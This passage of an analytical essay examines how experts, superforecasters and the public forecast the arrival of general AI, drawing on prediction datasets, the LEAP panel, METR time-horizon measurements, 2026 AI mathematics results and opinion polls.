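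AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* cleaned the collection, leaving 65 predictions. The six made before 1980 were all more optimistic than the median prediction, which was 30 years. If each were equally likely to fall on either side of the median, all six would be more optimistic only once in 64 times. So the earliest forecasters seem to have been unusually hopeful, but people who made public predictions were not typical. In a 1972 survey of more than 60 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years and 42% thought it would take more than 50. AI Impacts also found that public predictions tend to put human-level AI about ten years earlier than similar people do in surveys, perhaps because people with exciting views are keener to publish them.

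The collection also relies too heavily on a few sources. Muehlhauser found that 46 of 65 predictions came from the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists, or one blogger's interviews. Collectors who knew different researchers might have found different dates.

Forecasters who always say "twenty years" are too optimistic while the machine is more than twenty years away, and too pessimistic once it is closer. In the cleaned data, the number of years people expected to wait barely depended on when they made the prediction.

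A fairer method is to fix a list of tasks in advance and ask when machines will manage each one. Researchers asked AI experts to do this in 2016, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with what had happened by 2023. The typical expert expected machines to fold laundry as well as the best people by 2021 or 2022, and to write Python code for simple algorithms by 2026. Machines could write the code in 2021, five years early, but in 2023 they still could not fold laundry that well.

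## How the public judges the distance to general intelligence

Experts can make separate forecasts of when machines will do laundry and when they will write Python, but AGI covers nearly all such tasks. To judge how far off it is, people have to combine what machines do well and what they do badly into one estimate, and in late 2026 machines are much better at some tasks than at others.

### Proofs and office work

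AI's most striking successes have been in mathematics. According to Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* (2026), it became clear around mid-May 2026 that AI could solve some of the hardest problems in the subject. In August OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. Gowers wrote in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that he hadn't necessarily expected to see one of them solved in his lifetime.

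OpenAI followed on 6 October with an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The conjecture implies that, for many problems, no efficient method can improve even slightly on the standard approximate solutions. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, came in November. Armstrong and Sotala use the hypothesis as their example of a problem that needs insight.

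The same month, the research group Epoch AI published a test of six models on tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Measured against that standard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

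METR found a similar weakness when it added tasks that call for judgement to its tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) notes that METR rated one model "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, when a year earlier it had rated every model clearly below.

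Even within mathematics, language models' abilities were uneven in August. Gowers reasoned that they work so much faster than people that they would have produced far more results if they were better at every part of the subject. He expected his assessment to become outdated quickly, and the Unique Games proof came less than two months later.

Suppose general intelligence consisted of ten abilities and a machine had nine. Someone who averages them would say the machine is 90% of the way there. Someone who requires all ten would say it hasn't arrived, and that the remaining distance depends on how hard the tenth is, which may be impossible to judge from the other nine. They would agree on every fact about the machine. Assuming the tenth ability must be close because the machine has the other nine would be a version of the first-step fallacy, but there is no better reason to assume it is far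 off just because it is still missing.

### What the public expects

Some of the most detailed forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its organisers questioned AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests). The results from April and May 2026 appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

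Two of the questions used a measure called the time horizon. METR, which describes the measure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve of how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. A model with an 80% time horizon of eight hours should succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person eight hours, usually in much less time.

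| Median forecast | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon reaches eight hours | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Chance that most panellists agree AGI exists before 2100 | not given | 80% | 80% |
| Year in which they agree, if they do | not given | 2050 | 2047 |

The public expected AI to become able to do eight-hour tasks seven years later than the experts did. The Institute's summary gives no AGI date for the public, so we can't tell directly from the panel whether the public thinks AGI is nearer or farther away than experts do.

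All three groups were too cautious about 2026. The record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which was already above the public's median forecast for the whole year.

METR updated its measurements again on 20 November. Faisal reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can complete has kept doubling roughly every 3.6 months. He doesn't give a success rate for the working-week figure, so it can't be compared directly with the panel's forecasts. But METR has found very similar trends at 50% and 80% success, so the doubling time can be used for a rough check. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes log<sub>2</sub>(8 / 3.1), or about 1.4 doublings, which is about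 five months. On that trend, the 80% horizon passed eight hours in about October 2026 and will be near 14 hours at the end of the year, roughly four times what the panel expected.

The public's two median answers also fit together oddly. Three hours by the end of 2026 would mean one doubling in eight months, but going from there to eight hours in 2037 would mean each further doubling takes about seven years. Together, the answers imply that progress slows sharply after 2026, though the two medians may come from different people.

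### How much the benchmark shows

These comparisons are only as reliable as the time horizon. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) call the abilities in METR's November update "harder to measure". Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the older data, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% whichever assumptions it used. The horizons were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If such an error meant that the true horizon in May was only about 1.3 hours, the same doubling time would still bring it to eight hours by early 2027.

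Making tasks ten times longer does not always make them harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly all equally hard for the models. A steady doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete could therefore hide periods of fast and slow progress.

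A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about work inside the two companies. He estimates that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives the same models horizons 33 and 41 times as long.

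Someone who answered "2037" with ordinary office work in mind might then be less wrong than the benchmark suggests, although the panel's question was about the benchmark. Naam also discusses a problem with his figures, which is that some of the tasks may be impossible. Suppose nobody could do 15% of the jobs that staff give a model, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea was bad. The model then has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and it may manage that only on very short jobs. A person given the same jobs would also have a short time horizon.

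### What the panel means by AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute counts a system as AGI only if it is commercially available and costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must also do at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks better than a professional who outperforms 90% of their peers. A system that could prove the Riemann hypothesis but did poorly as a head teacher would not qualify. A footnote to the institute's summary instead defines the target as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That definition requires more skill but might allow a few occupations to be left out.

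The date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century. On that condition, the experts put the chance of AGI at 25% before 2039, 50% before 2050 and 75% before 2065. Someone who held these views, along with the median 80% chance of AGI by 2100, would put the overall chance at 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. It would pass 50% in about 2057.

Critics have found faults in the panel. An earlier round asked which of three scenarios, from slow to rapid, would best match AI in 2030. One critic complained that people who expected less than the slow scenario had no option to choose, since even that one had AI handling about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. The organisers replied that respondents only had to pick the closest match, and that some thought the slow scenario had already come true. The slow scenario also assumed that human-run labs would make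 nearly all scientific breakthroughs until 2030, which proved wrong in mathematics in less than a year.

A second complaint was that the question asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario, but the organisers reported the answers as probabilities. If someone is 60% sure that progress will be so fast that every panellist chooses "rapid", it isn't clear whether they should answer 60 or 100. According to notes on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the organisers revised their wording in response. The AGI question avoids this problem by asking directly for a probability, but the answer still depends on what other panellists will agree to call AGI.

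The public group is also unusual because it consists largely of keen participants in earlier research, weighted to match the American population. If they follow AI more closely than most Americans, the average American's forecasts could differ from the experts' more than theirs do.

### An earlier tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute had already compared forecasts with outcomes in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. In 2022 it collected forecasts from 169 domain experts and superforecasters on 172 questions, 38 of which now have answers. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance in 2022, and experts had given it 8.6%.

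One surprise proves little, since events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen, but forecasters also underestimated how well language models would do on three sets of test questions. On average, superforecasters had given the four AI outcomes a 9.7% chance, and experts had given them 24.6%. These four misses are weaker evidence than four independent ones would be, because the same improvement in language models lay behind them all.

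The tournament's forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. Superforecasters predicted that machines would be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year directly from the air, and experts predicted 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about both technologies, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Their better record on AI may partly reflect optimism about their own fields.

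Educated members of the public did far worse than either group. Their accuracy was 1.82 standard deviations below that of the median participant, roughly the gap between the 50th percentile and the 3rd. However, that score covers all 38 questions, including ones on nuclear weapons and renewable energy, so it doesn't show that the public expected too little of AI.

In the tournament, an algorithm that simply extended the current trend beat the individual forecasters, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

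People who study AI for a living still have trouble keeping up with its progress. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within two months, METR estimated a new model's horizon at about 12 hours, more than double the previous record of about five, and Cotra, who works there, decided that the forecast was much too conservative. The estimate was very uncertain, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

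According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, every group of expert forecasters it reviewed had also brought its AGI dates forward in recent years, though none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable. The public appears to be changing its view more slowly. The panel's members rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where credit cards score 7 and electricity scores 8. Over nine months the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 and the public's by 0.07.

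### The same public, different questions

The public looks cautious in the panel's results, but many American adults in the Sentience Institute's AIMS surveys expected AGI soon. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the panel's published figures for the public are about a software benchmark. A person might think machines will need another decade for such tests and still believe that AGI, as they picture it, is close.

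How close general intelligence seems depends a great deal on how people picture it. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, "Greg", presumably the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI had arrived, according to Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A few months earlier, the panel's experts had given a median estimate of 2050. Both could be right about what the machines can do if Brockman had a less demanding definition in mind.

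Many polls ask about intelligence without defining it or setting a date. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how likely it was that AI would "eventually" become more intelligent than people. No more than 30% chose any one of the six answers. Someone who expects this in five years could have chosen the same answer as someone who expects it in five centuries.

A question can also be out of date when people answer it. On 21 November 2026, YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026) asked Americans whether AI would one day solve problems that the best human mathematicians can't. By then AI had solved several that they had failed to solve for decades. Anyone who answered no was underrating machines that already existed. A yes is harder to interpret, because it could come from someone who had read about the proofs or from someone who thought such proofs were still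 a long way off.

Polls about whether people fear or welcome AI don't measure how capable they think it is. Quinnipiac (2026) found in March that 64% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in education, up from 54% a year before. Those people may think that AI teaches badly or that it does homework too well. Quinnipiac also asked Americans what they would rely on if AI had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Someone who still chooses the human is expressing a preference, since the AI's greater accuracy is a premise of the question.

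### Smarter than you?

A July 2026 poll bears more directly on the claim that people underrate themselves and overrate machines. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* reports that 33% of 1,110 American adults thought AI was currently better at thinking than the average person, and 29% thought it was worse. When asked to compare AI with themselves, more respondents again said it was better than said it was worse.

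This doesn't show that they were wrong, because "thinking" has no score. Their answers also varied sensibly with the kind of thinking:

| | AI is better than people | AI is worse than people |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that require factual knowledge | 44% | 18% |
| Questions that require complex reasoning | 33% | 28% |
| Questions that require creativity | 25% | 37% |

Other answers suggest that respondents weren't comparing abilities very carefully. They favoured AI over the average person by 4 points and over the average college professor by 1 point, a difference well within the poll's margin of error. If they had a particular level of ability in mind for AI, replacing the average person with a professor should have changed their answers more. Politics had a larger effect: 52% thought AI was better at thinking than Donald Trump, while 37% thought it was better than Barack Obama. People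 also rated the other party's intelligence much lower than their own party's, so their answers about AI and Trump may mostly reflect their opinions of Trump.

The public is less impressed when the comparison is with professionals, which is closer to what definitions of AGI require. In an earlier survey, YouGov asked people to compare AI with professionals at ten kinds of work. For eight of them, more people thought AI was worse than thought it was better. The exceptions were translation (42% better, 22% worse) and creating software, where opinion was nearly even (29% better, 27% worse). For diagnosing medical conditions, 20% thought AI was better and 43% thought it was worse. By then, chatbots working alone had outscored doctors in some trials on written cases, so at least part of the public may have been underrating them, although written cases are easier to diagnose than real patients.

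### Would the biases change the date?

None of these polls or panels measured both a person's biases and when that person expects AGI, so the idea that underrating oneself or overrating machines affects those expectations is still a hypothesis. It is reasonable, but it predicts less than it seems to.

As a simple model, let *H* be the level a machine has to reach, *M* the level machines have reached now, and *r* the number of points they gain each year. The wait is then

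(*H* − *M*) / *r*

In an invented example, the true values are 100, 70 and 5, so AGI is six years away.

| What the person believes | *H* | *M* | *r* | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 100 | 70 | 5 | 6 years |
| Underrates the human mind | 90 | 70 | 5 | 4 years |
| Overrates the machine | 100 | 80 | 5 | 4 years |
| Both | 90 | 80 | 5 | 2 years |
| Both, and expects slow progress | 90 | 80 | 1 | 10 years |

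The person in the last row has both biases in the claim and still expects AGI too late. People do seem to misjudge the rate of progress, since the forecasts that can be checked (the public's answers about time horizons, the Olympiad forecasts and Cotra's prediction) all predicted slower progress than occurred. So the date someone gives for AGI is poor evidence of whether they underrate or overrate today's machines.

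Projection could make people expect AGI sooner or later than they otherwise would. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would suggest to them that AI can do nearly everything, while a silly mistake about a train timetable would suggest that it can do very little. The panel closed on 11 May 2026, just before the run of mathematical results began. If projection matters, the public's AGI dates should have become much earlier since then, especially among people who have heard about the proofs but seldom use a chatbot for routine tasks.

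There is some evidence that beliefs about AI's ability are linked to beliefs about when general intelligence will arrive, at least among people who follow AI closely. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasters who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But the link isn't automatic. Epoch gives the example of two researchers, Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose AGI dates are far apart largely because they disagree about how much benchmarks reveal. In the model, they disagree about *H* and about whether *M* measures the right thing, and they could do so even if they agreed on every test score.

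Another possible explanation, which doesn't require a bias about minds or machines, is that many people have little experience of current AI. In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 63% of Americans had used AI but only 23% used it regularly. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* gives higher figures, with 72% having used at least one major tool and 27% using AI every day. Someone who last used a chatbot in 2024 may have judged it accurately but not know how well current ones perform. In the July poll, heavy users of AI were more likely than others to say that it was better than humans at all three kinds of question. But people who already think highly of AI probably use it more, so this doesn't show that experience changed their minds.

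Company statements should make people who believe them expect AGI sooner, but many people may not believe them, since 58% of those in the February poll trusted AI little or not at all. News reports could make people expect AGI either earlier or later. Newsroom America reports MIT Technology Review's view that people often misinterpreted METR's original chart. A reader who sees that AI can do "a week's worth" of human work may imagine an office worker's week, with its meetings and half-explained requests, but METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software tasks.

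An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would ask people to guess their own scores and a current model's scores on a range of tasks, and to say when they expect AGI under a fixed definition. They would then show half the participants the model's true scores, show a quarter their own true scores instead, and ask everyone for the date again. If the dates barely changed, people's misjudgments of themselves and the model would matter less to their forecasts than their beliefs about the speed of progress.
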